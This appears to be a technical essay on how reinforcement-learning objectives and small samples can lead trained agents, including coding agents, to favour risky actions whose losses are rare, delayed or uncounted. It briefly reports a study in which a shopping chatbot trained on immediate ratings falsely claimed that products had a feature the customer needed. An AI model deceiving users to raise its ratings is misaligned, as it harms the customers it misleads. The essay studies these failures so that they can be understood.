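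The gambling task violates the condition because the gamble that can give a reward of 1 does so half the time across all attempts, but every time among the attempts that received that reward. An earlier version of the theorem required the condition to hold given only the latest situation and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected version uses the whole history and requires a policy with memory.

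### Replacing the return with an average

The theorem suggests fixing this by labeling each attempt with something luck can't affect. Paster and colleagues built a method called ESPER to do this in three phases.

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. A second network tries to predict each next situation with the help of the cluster label, and the first network adjusts the clusters to make the label useless for that purpose. Putting everything into one cluster would achieve this trivially, so the label must also help to predict the agent's actions.
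2. ESPER computes the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy trains on the log as before, but with the cluster's average return in place of each attempt's own return.

In the gambling task, a good clustering groups attempts by action. A winning attempt with the gamble that sometimes pays 1 is then labeled −2.5, and only the safe action is labeled 1. Requesting a return of 1 now produces the safe action.

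The experiments compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a *value-based* method. Value-based methods estimate the average future reward of each action, so the estimate includes both wins and losses. The table gives the best average return each method achieved over three runs, where 1 is the highest possible.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
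|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the Connect Four task, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the log comes from a player who always drops pieces in that column, betting that the opponent won't block it, and the other half comes from a near-perfect player who could force a win. The log therefore mixes lucky wins with skilful ones. It is unclear how far the Decision Transformer fell short on this task, because the paper's text gives its average return as no more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24.

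The puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random, is closer to how developers usually train coding agents. The reward is 1 if the player builds a tile worth 128 and 0 otherwise, so there are no large losses to overlook when the model is asked for a success. The Decision Transformer still won only about 60% of games, compared with about 80% for ESPER. Its training data mixed games from a trained player and a random player, and the random player's lucky wins included bad moves. Training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve its results.

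ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its results can vary with its settings and the clusters it happens to find. On simulated robots, where chance plays little part, it performed about as well as the Decision Transformer. Paster and colleagues argue that the popularity of such near-deterministic benchmarks had hidden the problem of learning from lucky outcomes.

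### Inferring actions from assumed success

The same mistake appears in a more theoretical approach that treats decision-making as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is *e*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the step's reward and all rewards are zero or negative. The method then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took.

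In an environment without randomness, this leads to sensible behavior. In a random one, the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* comes out as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s')}\big],$$

where *V*(*s*′) is the value of the situation that follows and 𝔼 is the average over chance. A risk-neutral agent would use the plain average, 𝔼[*V*(*s*′)]. Because the exponential makes high values count for much more than low ones, one very good possibility can outweigh many terrible ones.

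Suppose a safe action always leads to a value of −6, while a gamble leads to a value of 0 one time in 100 and −100 otherwise. The gamble's average value is −99, but the formula scores it at log(0.01), or about −4.6, which is higher than the safe action's −6. Since the method makes each action's probability proportional to *e*<sup>*Q*</sup>, an agent that starts with no preference would take the gamble 80% of the time.

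Levine explains this as a false belief about control. Assuming that everything went well changes the inferred probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the agent's actions. The agent then behaves as if it could make bad outcomes of a risky action less likely, although it can't influence its luck.

The correction uses *variational inference*, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with the closest member of a restricted family. Levine restricts the family to distributions in which the environment's responses keep their true probabilities, so that only the policy can change. The best policy in that family maximizes

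$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big],$$

which is the expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. In the formula for *Q*, the plain average 𝔼[*V*(*s*′)] replaces the logarithm. The gamble in the example then has a value of −99, and the agent almost never takes it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, identifies this optimism with the failure of policies that take a desired return as input. Both are consistent with Russo's guarantee, because each method does raise the chance of what it defines as success. Levine's exponential turns a value of 0 into a success probability of 1, a value of −6 into 0.0025 and a value of −100 into practically nothing. The gamble's chance of "success" is therefore 0.01, four times the safe action's 0.0025. The conversion causes the problem because it almost erases the difference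 between −6 and −100.

### Scoring the best of several attempts

Several recent methods deliberately favor the best outcomes by training models directly to maximize *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or *max@k*, the expected score of the best of *k* attempts when scores are graded. Users of language models often sample several answers and keep the best one, and benchmarks often report pass@k.

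With pass-or-fail rewards and independent attempts, a policy that succeeds with probability *p* has

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@*k* rises with *p* for every *k*, so on a single task a policy can't improve its pass@*k* by choosing an action that succeeds less often. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the update for pass@*k* is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by *k*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>. In the 90%/50% example, where *p* starts at 0.7, this factor is about 0.11 for *k* = 4. Training still discourages the gamble, but only about a ninth as strongly as usual, because four attempts already include a success 99% of the time.

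The factor can do more harm when an agent has to use the same habit on many tasks. The agent described earlier can't tell its ordinary tasks (70% success with testing, 60% without) from its nearly hopeless ones (1% with testing, 9% without). On a single attempt, testing is slightly better overall. With eight attempts per task, the ordinary tasks almost always contain a success either way, so nearly all of the difference comes from the hard ones. Pass@8 is about 54% if the agent always tests and 76% if it never does. Training for pass@8 would therefore teach this agent to skip its tests on every task.

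*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training for pass@*k* can lower single-attempt success when the method gives extra weight to prompts whose updates make the model worse on other prompts.

With graded scores, training for the best of several attempts can favor a more variable policy even on a single task. *RSPO* gives an example of two policies with average scores of 6 and 5, whose expected best scores over two attempts (max@2) are 6 and 7.5. These numbers fit a first policy that always scores 6 and a second that scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Two attempts with the second policy include at least one 10 three times out of four, which gives 7.5. Ordinary training favors the first policy, while training for max@2 favors the second.

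The preference strengthens as *k* grows. The gamble from the cut-off example scores 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected best score in eight attempts is 0.83. That beats the safe action, which scores 0.8 every time, even though the gamble's average score is only a quarter as high.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) show the same effect in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, using a problem with a continuous choice. The policy aims at a number, and random error moves the result a little to either side. The score is the square of the result if it lies between 0 and 1, and 0 if it overshoots 1. As *k* increases, the best policy aims closer to 1, which causes more overshoots but improves the chance that at least one attempt lands just below 1.

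The max@*k* objective builds in premise 4. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form of the gradient that credits each attempt with its *expected improvement*, the average amount by which it beats the best of *k* − 1 others. An attempt that doesn't beat the best of the others gets zero for that comparison, no matter how far short it falls. The method then subtracts a baseline, so poor attempts do receive a negative push, but a disastrous attempt and a mediocre one can receive the same push.

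A different concern is "hitchhiking", as Zhang and colleagues call it. The most direct way to train for the best of *k* gives every attempt in a group the score of its best member, so a bad attempt gets a high score when it is sampled alongside a good one. These undeserved rewards cancel on average because the attempts are independent. Good and bad attempts are grouped with equally good attempts on average, and the best score among the other attempts works like a baseline. Hitchhiking still makes training noisier and less efficient, and both RSPO and the method of Takashiro and colleagues avoid it by crediting each attempt separately.

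### Exploration and disposable failures

Developers want these objectives mainly to encourage *exploration*, in which the model tries approaches it doesn't already favor. Ordinary training tends to concentrate a language model's probability on a few familiar solutions, which raises single-attempt accuracy but can leave the model unable to find better ones.

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* illustrates the problem with 100 actions whose rewards never vary. The best pays 1.0, and the policy starts out concentrated around another that pays 0.6. Ordinary training stays at 0.6. The paper's alternative maximizes

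$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big],$$

where β sets the appetite for risk. Values near zero give the ordinary average, and large values approach the maximum reward. With β at 4 or more, the policy escapes and finds the action that pays 1.0.

For β = 1, this is the same kind of expression that Levine treats as a defect. It can help here because the rewards are fixed. An action that scores 1.0 once will do so every time, so scores vary only because the policy still chooses different actions. A policy that always chooses the best action has both the highest average and the highest maximum, so it is best under both objectives. Many mathematics problems are similar, since a correct proof remains correct however often the model writes it. When the variation comes from luck, no policy can reliably repeat a lucky draw, and the two objectives can permanently favor different actions.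 In the example where the safe action scores 0.8 and the gamble averages 0.2, the formula ranks the gamble higher once β exceeds about 8.

In mathematics experiments by Walder and Karkhanis, training for success within several attempts modestly reduced single-attempt accuracy. Training Gemma 2 9B for pass@8 rather than pass@1 raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 37.1% to 42.6%, but lowered the share solved in one attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the eight-attempt figure rose from 55.4% to 59.0% and the single-attempt figure fell from 51.2% to 48.6%. Walder and Karkhanis also found that starting with a large *k* and reducing it during training could improve both measures. The risk-sensitive method with β raised pass@*k* on six mathematics benchmarks without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

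Preferring the best of many attempts is harmless if someone can easily check the attempts and discard the bad ones. A model that writes eight candidate programs in an isolated test environment wastes only computing time on the seven that fail. *The Tail and the Judge* (Ramasubramanian, 2026) identifies two ways that selecting from many attempts can go wrong. There may be no good candidates, or the judge may score them incorrectly. As an example of the second, a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted score tends to pick actions whose predicted scores are too high.

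The failed attempts must also be safe to discard. A team can't deploy eight untested fixes to a live booking service and keep only the one that worked, because the other seven may already have corrupted its data. An agent trained to maximize its best score over eight attempts may get only one attempt once deployed. The gamble that had an expected best score of 0.83 then scores 0.2 on average, while the safe action would have scored 0.8.

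## Early luck and small samples

A gamble's wins and losses cancel in the average update, but developers usually train a model only once. In that one run, each update changes which actions the policy takes next, so early luck can affect everything it learns afterward.

A softmax policy chooses between the two actions from earlier, a safe one that always gives 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. It starts with equal probability on each and updates after every attempt using Williams's rule with a step size of 1. The table shows the probability that it gambles after one or two attempts.

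| Attempts so far | Chance of gambling, no baseline | Chance with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble wins | 73% | 62% |
| Gamble loses | 50% | 38% |
| Gamble wins, then wins again | 82% | 71% |
| Gamble wins, then loses | 73% | 53% |
| Gamble loses, then loses again | 50% | 25% |
| Gamble wins, then safe action | 57% | 62% |
| Gamble loses, then safe action | 38% | 38% |

Without a baseline, a loss doesn't change the policy, so an early win keeps its full effect until the policy tries the safe action. With the baseline, a loss undoes most of an earlier win's effect, and the safe action doesn't change the policy because its reward equals the baseline.

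After an early loss the policy gambles less often, but each gamble moves the logits further, so the average update doesn't shift towards caution. With the baseline, the next gamble moves the gap between the two logits by 0.62 after a loss and by 0.38 after a win.

A larger step makes the first gamble almost decisive. With a step size of 10 and the same baseline, one win raises the chance of gambling to 99.33% and one loss lowers it to 0.67%. After the win, a loss only lowers the chance to 99.28%. After the loss, the policy gambles about once in 150 attempts, and a single win raises the chance to 99.28%. A second loss makes gambling so unlikely that the run is effectively stuck with the safe action.

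The logit gap stays at zero on average across runs, but after a few hundred attempts, the runs stuck on the safe action are about three times as far from zero as those that gamble. More than half of the runs must therefore be gambling for the average to remain zero. Oversized steps can thus favour a gamble even when the average update is neutral.

### Committing too soon

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call a policy's behaviour *committal* when it keeps raising the probability of whichever action it just took. A baseline that is too low causes this, because even poor results then count as better than expected.

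Their simplest example has two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, so even the worthless action always scores one point above the baseline. They train with natural policy gradient, which in this problem divides each update by the probability of the action taken. In 100 runs of 200 steps, 5% settled on the worthless action with the smallest of three step sizes, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest. They also prove that the chance of choosing the worthless action forever is above zero for every step size. Under their update rule, a policy that starts with equal probabilities has about a 24% chance of never trying the better action if the step size is 0.5, and less than a 1% chance if it is 0.1.

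Any baseline between 0 and 1 fixes this example, because every update then makes the better action more likely. A harder problem has three actions, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, which the policy initially chooses with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. The baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates can fall below 0.7, and choosing the middle action then makes that action more likely. Some of the 15 runs with this baseline settled on the middle action. When Chung and colleagues raised the baseline by 0.5, every run found the best action, although the updates were noisier.

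Every run also succeeded when the baseline was the policy's own average reward. GRPO's group average estimates this average. Filtered imitation is closer to having no baseline, since failures never push an action's probability down.

The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps. An agent started in one of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest. With low baselines, the policy became predictable sooner and often converged on behaviour that earned less than the maximum reward. With the lowest baseline, it got stuck on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit.

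*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains why some methods can get stuck permanently. Under ordinary softmax policy gradient, a policy that has chosen the same action *t* times in a row has a chance of trying something else that shrinks no faster than 1/*t*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. Under natural policy gradient, the chance can shrink exponentially. The corresponding sum is then finite, and the policy may repeat one action forever. The paper proves that any method with no outside information about which action is best has some chance of never reaching that action if it converges faster than 1/*t*.

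The proofs assume that each action has a fixed reward, so luck only affects which actions the policy samples. The trap therefore applies to safe actions too, and a policy can get stuck on one when a gamble would be better.

Ordinary policy gradient eventually stops favoring a worse action, but this may take a very long time. *Small steps no more* tested a problem with four actions whose average rewards ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs found the best action quickly. After a million attempts, one run in ten was still far from it with a step size of 100, and three in ten were with a step size of 1,000.

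The steps must be smaller when the actions' average rewards are closer together. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) guarantees steady progress if the step size is below a limit proportional to the square of the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions. If a gamble's average reward is 0.01 below the safe action's instead of 0.1 below, the limit is about 100 times lower, other things being equal.

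*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) gives a reason why learning is harder with more than two actions. While the policy still performs badly overall, the average update can favour the second-best action over the best one. Suppose a safe action always succeeds, a gamble succeeds 90% of the time and a third action always fails. If the policy chooses them 5%, 15% and 80% of the time, the average push is +0.041 on the safe action's logit and +0.107 on the gamble's. The gamble gains more because the policy tries it more often. If early luck put the gamble ahead, the average update extends its lead until the failing action is rare, and then starts to favour the safe action, weakly at first.

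Developers can reduce the risk of early commitment by making the policy keep trying every action. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient then reaches the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the updates correct for the changed sampling and the smallest probability of trying any action falls more slowly than 1/√*t*. A bonus for randomness also helps, but it keeps the policy from settling completely on the best action.

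### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Value-based methods favor the action with the highest estimated value. In a small sample, that estimate is often high partly by luck.

Suppose a learner tries each of ten coin-flip gambles once. Each gives 1 or 0 with equal chance, so its true average is 0.5. The chance that at least one wins is 99.9%, so the highest estimate is almost always 1. A safe action that always gives 0.6 is better on average than every gamble, but luck can't raise its estimate, so it looks worse than any gamble that won.

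*Q-learning*, a standard value-based method, uses such a maximum in every update. After an action gives reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, the method moves its estimate for that action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where *Q* is the current estimate and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Any overestimate in the maximum passes into the estimates for earlier actions. This is *maximization bias*, which van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, relates to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

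His roulette experiment shows how large the bias can become. The learner can place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away with $0. After a bet, it can bet again. Nearly every bet returns $0.947 on average, a loss of about five cents, so the best plan is to walk away. In each trial, Q-learning updated its estimates for all 171 actions, with γ set to 0.95.

After 100,000 trials, Q-learning with a learning rate that weighted all past results equally valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate that gave recent results more weight, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64. A player who bet forever would lose only about a dollar after discounting, so the estimates were wrong in sign as well as size. With many bets, there are many chances for one to get a high estimate by luck, and repeated updates compound the error. At this discount, a constant overestimate of $1 in the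 maximum can raise the estimates by as much as $19.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, *A* and *B*, and each experience updates only one, chosen at random. To update *A*, the method picks the action with the highest estimate in *A* for the next situation, but uses that action's estimate from *B*. The estimates in *B* come from different spins of the wheel, so a bet's lucky results in *A* give no reason to expect a high estimate in *B*. In the coin-flip example, this is like using the first flips to choose a gamble and a second flip to value it. The value then averages 0.5, below the safe action's 0.6.

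In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. It can underestimate values, because *A* sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, and *B* then gives that action's lower value. Both methods reach the correct values with unlimited data under standard conditions, so the bias comes from finite samples.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors of any kind can push up the maximum estimated value, whether they come from chance in the environment or from a neural network that fits the values imperfectly. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the usual neural-network version of Double Q-learning removes only part of this bias. GRPO and REINFORCE don't take a maximum over estimated values, so their updates don't have this bias.

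### The hot stove effect

Small samples can also make a learner too cautious. A learner that underestimates a gamble may stop choosing it and never discover the error, whereas one that overestimates it will keep choosing it and usually correct the estimate from further results. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold stoves as well as hot ones.

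An extreme case is a learner that gives up the coin-flip gamble permanently after its first loss and takes the safe 0.5 from then on. It gambles twice on average, and the chance that it is still gambling after ten tries is 1 in 1,024. A learner that stops after n tries has won n − 1 of them. Averaged over all such learners, the observed win rate is 1 − ln 2, or about 31%, although the true rate is 50%. The learner looks risk-averse even though its rule doesn't penalize variance.

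A learner following this rule would also drop much better gambles. If the gamble won 90% of the time, its average reward would be nearly twice the safe action's, but only about one learner in 200 would still be choosing it after 50 tries.

The problem is milder if the learner drops the gamble only when its observed average falls below 0.5. If the gamble wins 60% of the time, two-thirds of learners will still eventually drop it, many of them after losing the first try. If it wins 40% of the time, all learners will eventually drop it. The only permanent mistake learners can make under this rule is therefore to reject a good gamble.

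Denrell and March find that the bias affects new options as well as risky ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces it, but slow learners also persist longer with options that really are bad. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that the bias remains when a learner samples a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it. Most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability also underestimate an option's value under these conditions. In the simulations in *Learning to deal with risk*, adaptive learners likewise became risk-averse on average when the options had equal average payoffs.

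Experiments with people do not always show the effect. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert gave participants choices whose odds changed over time. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, but the typical participant did not become risk-averse.

### Which direction is more likely

The hot stove effect occurs only when learners see results for just the options they choose, as an agent does when it learns from its own attempts. It is strongest when a few losses are enough to make the learner stop trying an option. The roulette experiment did not meet this condition, because Q-learning updated every bet in every trial and so could not neglect one after a bad start. Maximization bias is strongest when there are many noisy options, there are few results for each, and estimates are calculated from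 other estimates.

Early luck also depends on how often a gamble fails. A coin flip often loses early, which can make a learner less likely to gamble again. A gamble that fails one time in 100 has a 61% chance of succeeding in all of its first 50 tries, so it will usually look safer than it is.

The clearest evidence of early luck in language-model training comes from puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. They trained small models from scratch on games in which a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Under the test rules, the hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. They varied how often the original training games showed this switch, then applied GRPO without dividing by the spread of scores.

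When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 such decisions, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of every 232, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Across 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of nine puzzle rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. Of two runs with the same set-up, one could learn it for all nine rules and the other for none.

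The best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. With about 10 such groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% with 35 groups and 90% with 80. For the same total number of attempts, larger groups did worse because there were fewer of them. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

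Mei and colleagues propose using an ensemble of policies to protect against an unlucky start. The puzzle results suggest that this approach is limited when the budget is fixed. Splitting one run's budget into eight fresh starts reduced the share of successful seeds from nine in ten to three in ten, because each restart discarded the earlier progress.

These experiments measure whether models learn a rarely tried action, not whether they prefer risk, since both the key and the hammer can fail. If the result carries over to coding agents, scarce data would favor a model's existing habits. A model that almost never runs tests might not learn to run them even where they would help, and one that almost never gambles might miss a gamble worth taking.

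*When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The models' scores improved mainly because they became better at exploiting options that already looked good. That could expose them to the hot stove effect, since they may drop an option after a few poor results. But greater exploitation alone doesn't show whether the models came to avoid risky options more than safe ones.

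*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested risk attitudes more closely by offering models nine coding contracts in sequence. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting and declining had the same expected profit. After failures, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts, although its predictions of success fell only slightly. The hot stove effect predicts a change in this direction, but the model was learning from earlier contracts in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The drop in acceptance was also too large for its lower predictions to explain, which points to risk aversion in addition to any misjudgment of the odds.

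## Losses that are rare, late or missing from the reward

Even unbiased training can teach a policy to gamble if the reward reflects the wins but not the losses. A disaster may be too rare to occur during training, come after the attempt is scored, or fall on someone whose losses the reward doesn't count. The reward may also have a floor that gives a catastrophe the same score as an ordinary failure. More training can in principle solve the rarity problem, but if the reward leaves out the loss, more training only makes the policy better at maximizing a reward that favors the gamble.

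### Disasters too rare to appear in training

Suppose each gamble has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance that a policy gambles 10,000 times without one is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905.$$

A policy would have to gamble about 300,000 times to have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

Now suppose the disaster scores −100,000, the gamble otherwise scores 1, and a safe action always scores 0.9. The gamble's true average is about zero. But in nine out of ten runs with 10,000 gambles, the gamble's observed average is exactly 1, so gambling looks better than the safe action. In most of the other runs, one disaster brings the observed average down to about −9. A developer who trains a single model will therefore probably get one that gambles. If that model gambles a million times in use, it will cause about ten disasters.

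The gap between testing and use can be much larger than this. Developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured such a gap in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 random episodes has a 91% chance of containing no falls.

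People who learn odds from experience have the same difficulty. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Other students had to learn the odds by clicking two buttons to see sample results for as long as they liked, and 28% of them chose the certain loss. Across six such problems, these students drew a median of 15 samples, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

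Students who sampled also neglected rare wins. When the choice was between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 20% of them gambled, compared with 48% of those who read the odds. Small samples therefore favor gambles that usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot, rather than risk in general.

Psychologists disagree about why people seem to give rare events too little weight when they decide from experience. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports Fox and Hadar's suggestion that sampling error explains this, but argues that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error explains. Sampling error alone can mislead a trained policy, because a disaster that never happens during training contributes nothing to any update.

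### Losses that come later or fall on others

The agent that repairs the booking service gets its reward when the service passes a final check. If its untested fix slowly fills the server's disk, the service may fail a week later, after the reward of 1 has strengthened the decision to skip the tests. Developers could wait a week before scoring each attempt, but this would make training much slower, and it would be harder to tell which action caused the failure.

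In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how early scoring affects chatbots that give shopping advice. Another language model played the customers, who couldn't see the products' details, and rated the chatbot right after each conversation. A purchase had a true value of −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed, and up to 1, depending on its price, if it was suitable. Buying nothing was worth 0. As training continued, the customers' satisfaction ratings rose while the average true value fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted.

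Making false claims, as that chatbot did, is different from taking a chance, but in both cases the reward arrives before the loss. Liang and colleagues then simulated the result of each purchase and showed it to the rater before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and true value both rose during training. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, as long as the simulation runs independently of what the chatbot told the customer.

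A loss can also occur before the reward is assigned but fall on someone else. If the agent's fix overloads a payment service that another team runs, a check of the booking service alone will still give a reward of 1. The reward can then accurately measure how well the agent did its assigned task while favoring a fix that does more harm than good.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that manages a company's money and stops collecting rewards if the company goes bankrupt. The company's human owners owe any remaining debts, so those debts don't reduce the agent's reward.

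### Rewards with a floor

The agent in that example has *limited liability*, because it can't lose more than it has. A pass-or-fail reward limits losses in a similar way, since corrupting bookings and failing harmlessly both score 0.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues show how a floor on a score can reverse the ranking of two actions. In their example, an assistant has one answer left to give. Its user's satisfaction score is 10, and the user will leave if it falls to zero. An answer that satisfies the user adds 10 to the score, one that dissatisfies them subtracts 20, and one that leaves them very dissatisfied subtracts 100. Because the score can't fall below zero, either bad outcome lowers it by only 10.

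| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The floor makes the extremely detailed answer look best because it cuts the rare loss from 100 to 10. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million would change nothing, since the assistant would still lose only 10. Developers could instead lower the floor. In this example, the moderate answer becomes the best choice again once the floor allows losses of more than 50. For cases where the floor can't be lowered, Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding results that the dangerous action can't produce, which here means giving a larger reward for asking the user for detail.

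A longer future can also discourage the gamble, because an agent that has to stop loses all its later rewards. In one example, the agent no longer chooses the risky answer when the horizon grows from 100 to 200 rounds. These results describe an ideal planner that knows all the odds, so they show which behavior the reward favors, but a model in training might not find that behavior.

### How GRPO can create its own floor

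GRPO's division by the spread of a group's scores can limit the effect of a disaster even if the reward counts it in full. In an invented example, a group of eight attempts contains four safe ones that pay 0.5 and four risky ones. Each risky attempt independently pays 0.6 with probability 99% and −100 with probability 1%. The risky action's average reward is therefore

$$0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.406,$$

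far below the safe action's 0.5. The table shows the advantages after GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread.

| Disasters in the group | Chance | Average advantage, risky attempts | Average advantage, safe attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.06% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One | 3.88% | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Two or more | 0.06% | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Overall average | | +0.95 | −0.95 |

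Training therefore favors the risky action. Most groups have no disaster, and in those groups, dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward difference of 0.1 into an advantage difference of 2. In a group with one disaster, the attempt that ended in disaster gets an advantage of about −2.65, and the other seven get about +0.38 each, including the three risky ones that got lucky.

The −2.65 is close to a hard limit. After the division, the advantages in a group of *G* attempts sum to zero and their squares sum to *G*. If one attempt has an advantage of −*x*, the others must sum to *x*, and the sum of all the squares is smallest when they share it equally. This gives

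$$x^2 + \frac{x^2}{G-1} \leq G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \leq \sqrt{G-1}.$$

With eight attempts, the size of an attempt's advantage cannot exceed √7, or about 2.65. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound and shows that an attempt's advantage approaches it as its reward becomes more extreme. A disaster that scores −1,000,000 therefore has almost the same effect as one that scores −100.

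Without the division, the average advantage is −0.453 for risky attempts and +0.453 for safe ones, so the average update correctly favors the safe attempts. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) proves a similar result for actions that add a risk of failure, although in its experiments training still failed to penalize some flawed actions, such as repetition, effectively. Removing the division may also not be enough if developers limit the size of each update, as they commonly do. In the example, the disaster's advantage is now about −88, compared with +0.05 for a typical risky success, so a limit would reduce the disaster's effect the most.

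Larger groups reduce the risky action's advantage, but slowly. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in groups of two, the division preserves only which attempt scored higher. In the example, when half of each group's attempts take the risky action, its average advantage is +0.98 in groups of two and +0.69 in groups of 64. It becomes negative only in groups of more than 500, and approaches −0.06 as groups grow further.

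Larger groups don't help if one event decides the result of every risky attempt, as in the earlier forecasting example. The risky action's average advantage is then +0.98, whatever the group size.

The closest published evidence is the overconfident forecasting in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, which also found that this error reinforces itself. As the forecasts become more overconfident, their scores spread out more when the unlikely result occurs, and dividing by this larger spread weakens the penalty further. *AlphaBet* derives a general rule that, in large groups sharing one random result, the update weights each result by its probability divided by the spread of scores it produces. A rare disaster that greatly widens the spread therefore affects the update as if it were even rarer.

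The division can also have measurable effects in larger models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward for giving varied answers and calculated that the division would shift the final mix of answers by up to 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters, trained with groups of four and eight, ended up within 0.01 of the calculated mix.

Li and colleagues treat extreme scores as errors that hide the differences between the other attempts, so their method limits how much one extreme score can affect the update. This makes sense if the score is faulty, but if it reflects a real disaster, the limit acts as another floor.

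### When one loss ends everything

An average over many separate attempts can also hide what happens to a single agent that keeps going. Rewards are *non-ergodic* when the average across many agents differs from one agent's average over a long time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a safe route, worth 80 points a trip, or a faster one through a crowd. The faster route averages about 89 points a trip, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. Training that scores each trip separately favors the faster route, on which the robot survives for only about 100 trips on average. Scoring 23 or more trips together would fix this, because the safe route then has the higher expected total.

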